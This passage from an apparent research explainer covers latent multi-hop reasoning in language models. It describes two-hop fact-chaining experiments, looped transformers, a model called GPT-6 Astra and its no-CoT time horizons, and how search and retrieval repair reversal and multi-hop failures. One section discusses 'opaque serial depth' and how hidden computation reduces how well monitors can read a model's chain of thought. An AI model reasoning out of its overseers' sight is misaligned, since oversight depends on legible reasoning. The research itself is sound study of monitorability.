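| Both from fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| Both from the prompt | Above chance |
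| First from fine-tuning, second from pre-training | About 20% correct |

The success with shared documents is the least convincing of the three. As Balesni and colleagues note, a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach the model to go straight from one to the other, the kind of shortcut the invented facts were supposed to rule out. The effect also weakened as the two facts moved apart. Adding a sentence or two about the couple's height and hobbies between them didn't hurt performance, but with facts about ten other couples in between, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss stayed better than chance.

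For the test with facts in the prompt, the researchers did no fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3 8B the facts about the right couple, randomly mixed with facts about ten others, and it had to answer immediately. Models don't always succeed at this kind of task either. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained models from scratch and gave them seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Even with eight billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, only the ordinary transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

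The last row of the table is the best evidence that latent chaining exists. Here the invented facts linked fictional people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". The models had already learned who created Scala in pre-training. Nobody had written about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, so a model could not have memorised the answer or picked up an association between her name and the creator's. Across 17 such datasets and 63 kinds of question, Llama 3 8B recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If nearly all of its correct answers came from questions where it could recall both facts, it combined them roughly 30% of the time, which leaves a gap of about 70% but is well above zero.

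Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can chain facts it learned separately if at least one of them comes from pre-training. That conclusion is broader than what they tested. In all 17 datasets, the invented fact came first and the fact from pre-training second, and later work suggests that the reverse order might well have failed.

Their more general lesson is that experiments can produce spurious failures. Someone who had run only the first experiment would have reported a basic limit of language models, when part of the failure came from how the experiment taught the facts. Fine-tuning on a few hundred couples from a made-up saga differs greatly from how a frontier model learns about the world. The researchers found that differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data and paraphrasing did not explain the contrast between invented and natural facts, and they could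 not say what did.

### Whether the facts sit in the right order

The most intuitive explanation for the failure is that the model stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, so the forward pass is already past the birthplace when it identifies Hay as Russ's spouse.

How often would this happen by chance? Assume that training puts each fact in one place only, at a random depth, independently of the others. Then *k* facts can sit in *k*! different orders, all equally likely, and only one of them works:

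*P*(usable order) = 1/*k*!

If the facts sit at random depths in the model, the chance that they are in the right order is 1/2 for two facts, 1/6 for three, and 1/24 for four. Balesni and colleagues give only the figure for two facts, and they treat it as a lower bound because a model may hold a fact in more than one place. If the model holds two copies of each of two facts, the chain breaks only when both copies of the second fact lie below both copies of the first. That happens in one arrangement out of six, so the chance of success rises from 1/2 to 5/6. These odds apply only within a single pass. Once the model has written "Hay", the next pass starts again from the bottom layer, and the order of the facts no longer matters.

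Biran and colleagues looked for the two lookups inside six models with about 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They copied a vector from a model as it read "the performer of *Imagine*", put it into a different prompt in place of a placeholder name, and had the model describe whatever was there. If it described John Lennon, the vector must have carried information about him. This worked in 41–78% of cases, nearly always with vectors from the early layers. The final answer, Yoko Ono, tended to appear in later layers and at the last word of the question. In the 80-layer version of Llama 3, on questions it got right, Lennon first appeared around layer 27 on average and Ono around layer 31.

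If the model identifies Lennon too late in the pass, giving it more layers after that point should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with a method they call back-patching, which takes a vector from a later layer, puts it back at the same position in an earlier one, and lets the pass continue. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This is good evidence that the upper layers sometimes lack knowledge that the lower layers have. But they tried many pairs of layers and counted a success if any of them worked, so the 66% isn't the accuracy of a method that one could use without knowing the answer.

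Biran and colleagues also report that the bridge generally appeared later on questions the models failed, but their averages show this in only four of the six models. The bridge appeared as much as three layers later in Llama 3 8B, but slightly earlier in the two models that didn't fit the pattern.

The results for the invented couples are harder to explain by the order in which the layers happened to store the facts. If random order were the only obstacle, the models should have answered about half of the held-out questions, but they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues then forced the order by training the marriages into layers 0–12 of Llama 3 8B with the other layers frozen, then the birthplaces into layers 12–24. Finally, they trained all the layers on two-hop questions. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

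In another attempt, the researchers added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing Hay at layer 10 whenever it read "Russ's spouse". The model learned to do this for the couples in its two-hop training examples but not for the held-out ones. As they acknowledge, the signal encouraged the model to find the bridge but not to use it for a second lookup.

### When the model finds the bridge but can't use it

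Balesni and colleagues guess that the model represents Hay in two different ways. When it learns "Russ's spouse is Hay", Hay is an output, and the vector only has to make the word "Hay" likely. When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", Hay is an input, and the model starts from the vector it forms when it reads her name. A two-hop question requires the model to use the first kind of vector in place of the second. If the later layers process the two differently, the model fails to combine the facts even when they are in the right order.

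*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) later gave this idea direct support. In its experiment on two-hop questions, researchers replaced the vector at the end of the first-hop description with the one the model forms when it reads the bridge entity's name in a neutral sentence. Accuracy on the second hop rose from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the entity in the question gave 22–34%, so the swap achieved most of the gain from naming it. The vector's timing mattered as well as its form, since the swap worked in roughly layers 2–10 of one model and 6–12 of another but failed in late layers. Even with the entity named, the models got most questions wrong, so they also have problems that fixing the bridge representation would not solve.

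Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for the mismatch in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The model saw every fact individually, along with 273,600 two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts. The other 5% never appeared in a chain during training, so the researchers could test chains in which the first fact, the second, both or neither came from that 5%.

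| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in chains | Seen in chains | 100% | 100% |
| Seen only singly | Seen in chains | Over 80% | 97% |
| Seen in chains | Seen only singly | Near zero | 97% |
| Seen only singly | Seen only singly | Near zero | 84% |

The ordinary model could use an unpractised fact as the first hop but never as the second, even after 3.5 million training steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier experiments with the same result, in which a model could use a fact as the second hop only if the fact had appeared as a second hop during training.

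Zhang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what the upper layers are trained to do. When the model answers a single-fact question about Hay's birthplace, the lower layers have produced a vector for "Showing" by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. In a two-hop question, the lower layers have only identified Hay by layer 5, so the upper layers must look up her birthplace. They have never been trained to do this for a fact that the model saw only on its own.

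Two tests support this. For single facts, a linear formula predicts the final vector almost perfectly from the one at layer 5, which suggests that the layers in between do little computation. The fit is much worse for two-hop questions. The researchers also stopped the last word of the question from drawing on earlier words in layers 6–8. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on single facts barely changed.

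This partly revives the layer-order account, with one correction. In Zhang and colleagues' model, training on single facts puts all of them in the lower layers rather than at random depths. The second fact is therefore always too low, and the failure rate is close to 100%, where random placement would give 50%. This would also explain most of the results with the invented couples. The held-out facts had never appeared in any chain, which is the bottom row of the table. The creator of Scala had probably appeared in many sentences that refer to Scala indirectly, which would put the Nadia questions in the second row, where even the ordinary model succeeds. If so, chaining a natural first fact to an invented second one should fail. The high score for countries on SOCRATES might have a similar cause, since writers often refer to a country through a person or place in it, but this is a conjecture.

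It also suggests why forcing the order didn't help. Llama's middle layers learned to retrieve Hay's birthplace from the vector the model forms when it reads "Hay", but a question about Russ's spouse gives those layers a different vector.

The last column of the table shows results for a remedy called a looped transformer. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the vectors effectively go through the same four layers twice. A fact the model learns the first time through is then available the second time. Sharing weights also forces the two kinds of vector into the same format. The similarity between the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 and its vector at layer 1 rose from about 0 to 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. On real facts from Wikidata in ordinary language, looped models scored 74–79% when only the second fact was unpractised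 and 62–66% when both were.

These are small models, and the results vary with their size. A looped model with only four layers reached around 10% on chains of two unpractised facts. The eight-layer model's score is 84% in the paper's main results but about 60% in its appendix. Zhang and colleagues tried only a single loop. They also showed that looping isn't strictly necessary. Training the ordinary model's upper layers directly on vectors for the unpractised facts substantially improved its results on the chains it had been failing, though this required an extra stage of training.

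### What each extra hop costs

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, measured how much practice a model needs to chain two, three and four facts, and how fast that amount grows with the length of the chain. (This Yao is Yuekun Yao, not the Yao of *ReAct*.) They trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture from scratch on an artificial world of 500 people and 20 relations, with questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The training data included all the single facts and a sample of the questions, and they tested the model on questions outside that sample.

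With 20,000 two-hop training questions, the model correctly answered 99.9% of new two-hop questions. With the same number of three-hop training questions, it scored 2.5% on three-hop tests, and it needed ten times as many to reach 94.6%. On four-hop tests, it scored 6.3% with fifty times as many training questions and 100% with a hundred times as many. In a smaller world, with 250 people and ten relations, it needed five times as many training questions for three hops as for two, and twenty times as many for four.

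Yao and colleagues drew their test questions from the same pool as their training questions, so the 99.9% does not contradict the result with the invented couples, where training on 450 chains taught the models nothing that carried over. On average, each second-hop fact had already appeared in about ten training chains, so the model only had to combine practised facts in new ways, as in the top row of Zhang and colleagues' table.

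The amount of training data needed rises so quickly because each extra step multiplies the number of possible questions. From any one person, 20 relations give 400 two-hop questions, 8,000 three-hop questions and 160,000 four-hop questions. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, the basic 20,000 training questions were enough. A long chain is therefore not hard to learn if its early steps always use the same relations. The claim that the data requirement grows exponentially rests on three chain lengths, but it fits this explanation well.

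The number of layers also matters. In the model that had mastered four-hop questions, the researchers swapped in vectors from questions with a different person at one point in the chain and watched for changes in the answer. Changing the first bridge entity had its main effect in layer 1, changing the second had its effect in layers 2 and 3, and changing later ones had its effect in higher layers. The model worked through the chain layer by layer, so a longer chain needs more layers.

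Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For a transformer with *L* layers, *d* hidden units, *H* attention heads and numbers stored to *p* bits, answering *k*-hop questions requires

*L* ≥ *k* / (8*pdH*)

for at least some sets of relations. The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on which person the question is about. In this formula the required depth grows linearly with the number of hops, which matches what they saw inside the model, but it is far too weak to account for any failure in practice. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 hidden units and 12 heads. At 16 bits, the right-hand side only exceeds one layer for chains of more than a million hops. The practical case for a depth limit comes from the experiment with swapped vectors and from Biran and colleagues' back-patching.

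Training on easier questions first can greatly reduce the number of training questions a model needs. When Yao and colleagues trained the model on two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, it learned four-hop questions with five times the basic number of training questions, down from a hundred times. Three-hop questions took twice the basic number. Mixing in the same easier questions from the start gave only modest gains. The model trained in stages seems to build the lookup for the first hop in its lowest layers and then add the later hops in the layers above, whereas a model that starts with four-hop questions has to learn the whole chain at once.

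## How far the limit moved in 2026

In Yao and colleagues' experiment, longer chains took up more of the model's layers, and every model has a fixed number of layers. So there must be a limit to how many steps a model can take without writing something down, but this doesn't establish whether the limit is three steps or three hundred. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which got much further without written steps than the company's earlier models.

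### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Within a forward pass, each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so a chain of dependent steps cannot have more steps than the model has layers, however long the prompt is.

The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this observation into theorems in 2023. They proved that a transformer that answers at once can do no more than a certain kind of circuit with a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits can't solve some simple step-by-step problems, such as tracking five objects through an arbitrarily long series of swaps, though nobody has proved this. A model that writes out steps before answering can track the swaps if the number of steps can grow in proportion to the input's length. If the number can grow as any polynomial in that length,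 the model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Steps help very little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the length.

These theorems describe what happens as the input grows without limit and the number of layers stays the same. They don't determine whether a particular model can follow four swaps, or forty, in one pass. That depends on the model's depth, its training and the kind of step, and we can only find out by testing it. The theorems gave no reason to expect failure at four hops, so a model that manages longer chains than its predecessor doesn't contradict them.

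### Opaque serial depth

Safety researchers use the term "opaque serial depth" for the longest chain of dependent computation that a model can run without passing its state through readable text. In an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one forward pass.

Researchers disagree about how much opaque depth is too much. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes a generous threshold from the safety researcher Fabien Roger, who regards a model as relying mainly on text if no path of more than 100,000 sequential operations bypasses the text. A forward pass of GPT-3 has about 400 operations in sequence, so GPT-3 could run 250 passes in a row without going through text and stay within that limit. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, thinks such limits are meaningless. The circuit complexity experts he consulted agreed that a depth limit restricts a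 system much only if the limit is very low.

Some evidence supports Irving's view. A model's no-CoT time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model solves with a 50% success rate without written steps. In experiments on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), this horizon doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. The researchers aren't confident in the 1.3 figure because the experiments had several confounders.

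### How a looped transformer works

A developer can add depth without adding layers by using the same layers more than once. A looped transformer typically works as follows:

1. The first few layers process the text as usual.
2. A block of middle layers processes the resulting vectors.
3. The block's output goes back to the start of the block, and the same layers, with the same weights, process it again.
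4. After a certain number of rounds, the vectors go on to the last few layers, and the model produces a token.

In some designs, the repeated block is the whole stack of layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026, sends its vectors through all 22 of its layers twice, so it does 44 layers' worth of computation with the weights of 22. Huginn, an experimental model from 2025, has two opening layers, a block of four and two closing layers. It can run the block 64 times, for a total of 260 layers' worth of computation. Looping takes roughly as much computation as using that many separate layers, but needs less memory for weights. Since it adds no weights, it adds no room to store facts.

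The model writes nothing between rounds, so each round adds to its opaque serial depth. But the loop ends when the model emits a token. For the next token, the model starts again from the bottom and draws on earlier positions only through attention, as any transformer does. Older recurrent networks instead pass a hidden state from word to word through an entire text, so the chain can grow without limit.

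A transformer that loops a fixed number of times still has a fixed depth, so the theorems continue to apply. Merrill and Sabharwal have since shown that a looped transformer can track the five objects if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

### How many passes a chain of facts needs

Looping should be particularly useful for chaining facts, since it gives the model another chance to look up a fact that it has already passed. Suppose that a question requires three facts, and that the model stores the first at layer 30, the second at layer 50 and the third at layer 10. The first pass finds the first two but is by then far above the third, which has to wait for a second pass. The model needs an extra pass each time the next fact lies lower in the stack than the one before it:

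passes needed = backward jumps + 1

Three facts can lie in six orders. One has no backward jumps, four have one, and one has two, so two passes are enough for 5/6 of three-fact chains. For four facts, the 24 orders divide into 1, 11, 11 and 1, with zero, one, two and three backward jumps. Two passes are therefore enough for 12 of the 24, or half. If all orders are equally likely, the share of chains that a model can complete is:

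| Facts in the chain | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | All | All |
| 3 | 1/6 | 5/6 | All |
| 4 | 1/24 | 1/2 | 23/24 |
| 5 | 1/120 | 27/120 | 93/120 |

With two passes instead of one, twelve times as many four-fact chains work. Like the one-pass odds, these figures assume that each fact sits in one place, at an independent random depth. They also assume that the loop covers all the layers where facts are stored, and that the vector at the end of one pass is in a form the lower layers can use in the next, which was a problem for the ordinary models in the two-hop experiments.

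Extra passes can help even when the total depth of computation stays the same. An 80-layer model that runs once and a 40-layer model that runs twice both do 80 layers of computation in sequence, but under these assumptions the first can follow 1/6 of three-fact chains and the second 5/6. The gap would narrow if the 80-layer model used its extra weights to store second copies of facts in its upper layers.

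The assumption that facts are stored at random depths probably overstates how much looping helps. In Zhang and colleagues' small model, facts that appeared only on their own in training were all stored in the lower layers. In that case, nearly every hop requires a return to an earlier layer, so two passes allow two hops but not three.

### What is known about Astra's design

The claim that Astra is a looped transformer comes from Amir Efrati of the technology publication The Information, who reported it the week of the release, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. He wrote that the approach resembled Huginn's and that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible.

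Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours that the "depth of the computation graph" in the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, also paraphrases Pachocki and several colleagues as saying that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki doesn't mention loops in the quoted sentence, which would be equally true of a model that added ordinary layers instead. His comparison is also hard to turn into a number, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth.

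Astra still writes a chain of thought, and samples of it appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. Kahn's claim that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer is therefore wrong for Astra.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs three or four loops over a stack somewhat shallower than GPT-4's. Greenblatt pointed out that Pachocki's statement is consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI currently sets low but could easily turn up. It is unclear whether turning it up would improve the model. In the post's survey of looped models, Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, while two larger or more recent models use four and two. However, the post's author had an AI model write the survey and had not read most of the papers.

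### Longer and longer questions

In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao hypothesised that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, according to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. To test how far Astra had come, Rohan Subramani wrote 24 prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and gave them to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He told the models to give the answer as their first token. Each model answered every prompt at least 20 times, for 540 samples per model, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all of them.

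One group of questions asks for a chemical element. The shortest version asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor whose name Belgrade's international airport bears. The model has to find the inventor, count the letters and look up the element. Subramani then made the question longer by describing Belgrade in place of naming it:

| How the question identifies the city | Steps | Astra | Sol |
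|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Counting each lookup or operation as one step, Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five steps when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two to three. Astra did better with common facts. It always found a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as a grain, even when the question identified the grain only as the source of a country's national drink, and the country only by its flag. Sol got that version right 5% of the time. Both models scored zero when they had to decode a short message from one example of the code.

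The scores for four and five steps come from 50 runs each, too few to tell 70% from 62%. The 20% for the longest version is four correct answers out of 20. Most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that guessed among the six corresponding elements would be right about one time in six, and Astra may have done little better. Astra could also have skipped some steps. Few capitals have an airport named after an inventor, so a model might find the right one without working out which river the question means. Subramani accepts that this kind of skipping may have happened on some questions but thinks it unlikely for most. The fall in accuracy as he added steps supports his view, since a model that ignored the river would have done equally well on all the longer versions.

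These results fit the idea that Astra gets more than one chance to look up each fact, but we can't use them to test the fractions above, because those fractions are shares of many different chains, while Subramani ran a few hand-picked questions many times.

Astra can manage many more hops on a more mechanical task. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports perfect accuracy on a chained-lookup test with up to ten hops. In Greenblatt's test with complete tables in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 managed three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time, even with the question and tables repeated. The number of hops a model can manage depends on whether it has to recall each fact or only match strings.

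### Measuring the limit in minutes

Hops are hard to count in a maths problem or a piece of code, so researchers use the no-CoT time horizon as a common scale for such tasks. They collect tasks with known or estimated human completion times, have the model answer immediately, and fit a curve of its success rate against those times. The horizon is the completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on maths problems and found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months.

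At that rate, the best models would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured Astra at 30.9 minutes on competition maths, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published these figures in the system card, along with the institute's warning that contamination (exposure to the test problems, or close copies of them, during training) may have inflated Astra's result.

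*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, using 37 benchmarks from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*. These include science questions, puzzles, coding and sabotage detection. The main estimate comes from the 31 benchmarks with single-token answers. On these, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 3.0 minutes. The researchers say Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. *Think Fast* had forecast a horizon of about 30 minutes for the end of the decade.

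Astra can't be run with reasoning switched off (Willison, 2026), so the researchers used its lowest reasoning setting, prompted it to answer from immediate recall, and checked that it had produced no reasoning tokens. They had tested GPT-5.5 with a different prompt, which could account for a little of the gap.

#### Ten benchmarks that don't exist

The 15 to 40 minutes rests on an unusual assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite has too few long tasks to show where its success runs out. A curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with an interval that ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task. The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. The result depends heavily on how many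 such benchmarks they add:

| Data behind the curve | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The 31 real benchmarks | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| Plus one zero score, at 2 hours | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| Plus three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| Plus ten, at 2 to 96 hours | 23 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |

These horizons are medians over thousands of resamplings of the data, which is why the first is 7.2 hours although the single best fit gives 2.5 hours. When the researchers instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's scores barely varied, the best fit gave 9.2 minutes. They think this is probably too low because it excludes the tasks Astra does best.

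In the comments on the post, some readers objected to the invented zeros. One wrote that a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours would not be surprising, given the scores on the longest real tasks. This reader would conclude only that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would be above eight minutes. The researchers replied that the curve without the zeros is uninformative too, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, so there are surely long tasks it would fail.

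Both sides have a point, as the fitted curves themselves show. The curves have the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*s*</sup>)

where *p* is the success rate after correcting for guesses, *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *s* is the steepness. For the real benchmarks, *h* is 150 minutes and *s* is 0.276. That curve gives Astra a 27% success rate on tasks that take a person 96 hours, which is hard to believe of an immediate answer. With the ten zeros, *h* is 18.7 minutes and *s* is 0.554. The new curve gives 26% on two-hour tasks, although the researchers had assumed a score of zero for tasks of that length.

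The horizon at 80% reliability depends much less on the assumption, because the real benchmarks contain plenty of short tasks. It is about a minute and a half with the zeros and one minute without them. So Astra reliably solves only tasks that a person could do in a minute or two, and its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

The slow decline comes partly from mixing very different skills. On individual benchmarks, the 50% horizon ranges from 15 seconds for KenKen, a number puzzle, to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. The reader who objected to the zeros also cited a post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as a sign that Astra's no-CoT skills are unusually uneven. A single horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether Astra can do a given 20-minute task without writing anything down.

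The horizons don't prove by themselves that Astra beats GPT-5.5, whose 95% interval reaches from under a minute to 62 minutes. The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence. Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37, and some of the gains are very large:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual patterns) | 1% | 55% |
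| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chained lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Filler tokens raised some of Astra's scores further. Adding 500 counting tokens after the question raised its accuracy on competition maths by about 12 percentage points, so the scores in the table understate what it can do without written reasoning.

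### Looping, general capability or contamination

Contamination could explain part of the maths result. UK AISI raised the possibility itself. The 24-minute horizon on the competition maths in the *Think Fast* suite isn't an independent check if Astra saw those problems too. But contamination can't easily explain Subramani's results. He suspected it before he ran his test, but largely gave up the idea when Astra answered questions he had just made up.

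OpenAI's researchers attribute the change mainly to general capability. Pachocki writes that as pre-training improves, models become much smarter even without verbalized reasoning. His colleague Tomek Korbak puts the related decline in monitorability (how well a reader can tell from the written reasoning what the model is doing and why) down to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture. *astra is hard to monitor* argues that the change is too big for general capability to explain. Its author would have expected a horizon of five to nine minutes on UK AISI's test, given Astra's general capabilities. Subramani objects instead that "more intelligent" doesn't explain how a model fits more lookups into the same pass.

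Some possible answers to Subramani don't involve looping. Better training could lead a model to store second copies of facts in its upper layers, keep the bridge entity in a form that later layers can use, or merge two common steps into one. The earlier experiments on two-hop questions showed that such changes can make a large difference. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of these changes happened in Astra.

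Looping is a more specific mechanism, and the layer-order arithmetic shows how it could have a large effect even if total depth hardly changed. Greater depth might also be enough. If the horizon doubles with every 1.3-fold increase in layers, twice the depth would lengthen it about sixfold, from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to about 19. This estimate assumes that Astra is twice as deep as GPT-5.5, but Pachocki compared its depth only with GPT-4's. It also assumes that a repeated layer is worth as much as a new one, which *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* doubts.

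Looping probably contributed to the gains if the press reports are right, but the published evidence doesn't show how much. Several of the largest gains are on tasks that need many steps in sequence, as one would expect from looping, but sudoku and KenKen also need many steps and improved much less. Astra also gained 25 points on GPQA Diamond, which depends heavily on knowledge. OpenAI could measure the effect of looping by training an unlooped model of the same total depth on the same data and giving both models Subramani's questions.

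## What search and retrieval repair, and what they leave

Search and retrieval put the facts a model needs into its context, which reduces what it has to do in a forward pass, while looping and better training increase what it can do in one. A weak model given the right page can answer a question that a much stronger model would get wrong from memory.

### How an index gets round the reversal curse

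A search engine answers queries from an index that it builds in advance. The simplest kind lists, for every word, the documents that contain it, like the index at the back of a book. If a page contains the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the index lists that page under "Cruise" and under "Pfeiffer", and the order of the names makes no difference. A model that has to name Pfeiffer's son can then proceed like this:

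1. The model copies "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" from the question into a query.
2. The search engine returns the page, which puts the sentence into the model's context.
3. The model reads the sentence and answers "Tom Cruise".

None of the steps requires the weights to store a link from Pfeiffer to Cruise. Step 3 involves reversing the sentence, but even GPT-3 could do that when the text was in its prompt.

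### How search supplies the bridge entity

On a two-hop question, the first search result puts the bridge entity into text, and the model uses it to write the second query. This removes the main obstacles found in the two-hop experiments. The order in which the layers store the facts no longer matters, and the model receives the bridge entity's name in the form it learned to use. The model also needs no practice at recalling the second fact as a second hop, because the second search returns that fact as text.

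Press and colleagues built a procedure of this kind, called self-ask, in the 2022 paper that named the compositionality gap. Their prompt contains worked examples that teach the model to write a follow-up question, answer it, and continue until it can answer the original question. For Russ, the model would ask whom he married, answer "Hay", and then ask where Hay was born. The follow-up questions have a fixed format, so a short program can stop the model after each one, send the question to a search engine, and paste in the result. Self-ask also works without the search engine, so comparing the two versions separates the benefit of splitting up the question, which the model does in both, from the benefit of looking up the facts.

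Long chains remain harder than short ones even with search. On *MedBrowseComp* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions, accuracy fell steadily as the number of hops rose, and retrieved text helped less on longer chains. Agents that could search repeatedly did better. OpenAI's o3 answered 19 of 50 questions with ordinary search and 25.5 with its deep research version, which browses in many steps. Some decline is inevitable if each hop can go wrong. An agent that gets each hop right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will correctly answer 64% of two-hop questions (0.8²) and 33% of five-hop questions (0.8⁵).

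### Why written steps help more with two hops than with reversal

| Condition | Reversing a fact | Two-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, immediate answer | Near zero if the model learned the fact in one direction only | From chance level to about 80%, depending on the facts |
| Closed-book, chain of thought | Works if the model can list candidates and check them | Usually works if the model can recall both facts |
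| Relevant text supplied, immediate answer | Almost always works | Often works, but less reliably |
| Agent that searches | Works if a query finds a document with both names | Works if the model finds the bridge entity and searches for it |

Chain of thought fixes most two-hop failures because the model learned each hop in the direction the question uses. Writing the intermediate answer, "Hay", splits a hard question into two steps that are each easy for the model.

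A reversed fact doesn't break down into easy questions this way. To find Pfeiffer's son, the model has to go through candidates and recall each one's mother, so the number of lookups depends on the number of candidates. A two-hop question takes two lookups no matter how many people the model knows about.

We can estimate how much searching a model would need to do from Berglund and colleagues' list of 1,000 celebrities. Suppose the model knows that Pfeiffer's child is on the list but has no other clue. If it writes down 50 of the names at random, the right one will be among them 5% of the time. GPT-4 could name about 79% of the celebrities' parents, so at that rate the model would succeed about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.79). To reach 79%, it would have to go through all 1,000 names, whereas with an index it would need only one query. A shared surname or a known profession would shorten the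 search considerably, but the model may never list an obscure person.

### Retrieval that always finds the right document

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, tested how much retrieval can repair when it always finds the relevant material. The title comes from rat experiments that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they later returned hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right places, so they must have learned where the food and water were before they needed either. Lampinen and colleagues argue that AI systems mostly lack this ability. They argue that training on a text teaches a model to predict that text, but doesn't generally let it use what else follows from it. They count the reversal curse and failures on multi-hop questions as examples.

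They trained models from scratch on four kinds of task. In each, the models saw some information during training that they never had to use:

| Task | Training includes | Test asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 20,000 facts about made-up entities, and the reverse of 19,800 of them | The 200 missing reverses |
| Codebooks | Definitions of 4,096 codes, and coded messages that leave out some symbols of certain codes | Messages that use only those symbols |
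| Categories | 11,000 short texts about 1,100 entities and their properties | Reversals and other inferences, with 64 options |
| Mazes | Routes to 15 of the 20 objects in each maze | Routes to the other five |

Coda-Forno and colleagues' model with ordinary training stayed near zero on a task with the same design as the reversal task. The codebook task shows that the problem extends beyond reversed sentences. A model could recite a code's definition and encode a message correctly when the definition was in its prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, it scored close to zero on symbols it had never used in a message from that code.

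The researchers then gave the models oracle retrieval, in which the retriever uses information a real one wouldn't have. For every question, in training and in testing, they put at least one relevant training document into the context. In most tasks they added random documents, for a total of three to seven. The models now did very well on the missing reverses and the unused symbols. Neither irrelevant documents alone nor larger training batches helped, so the gain came from the content of the relevant document.

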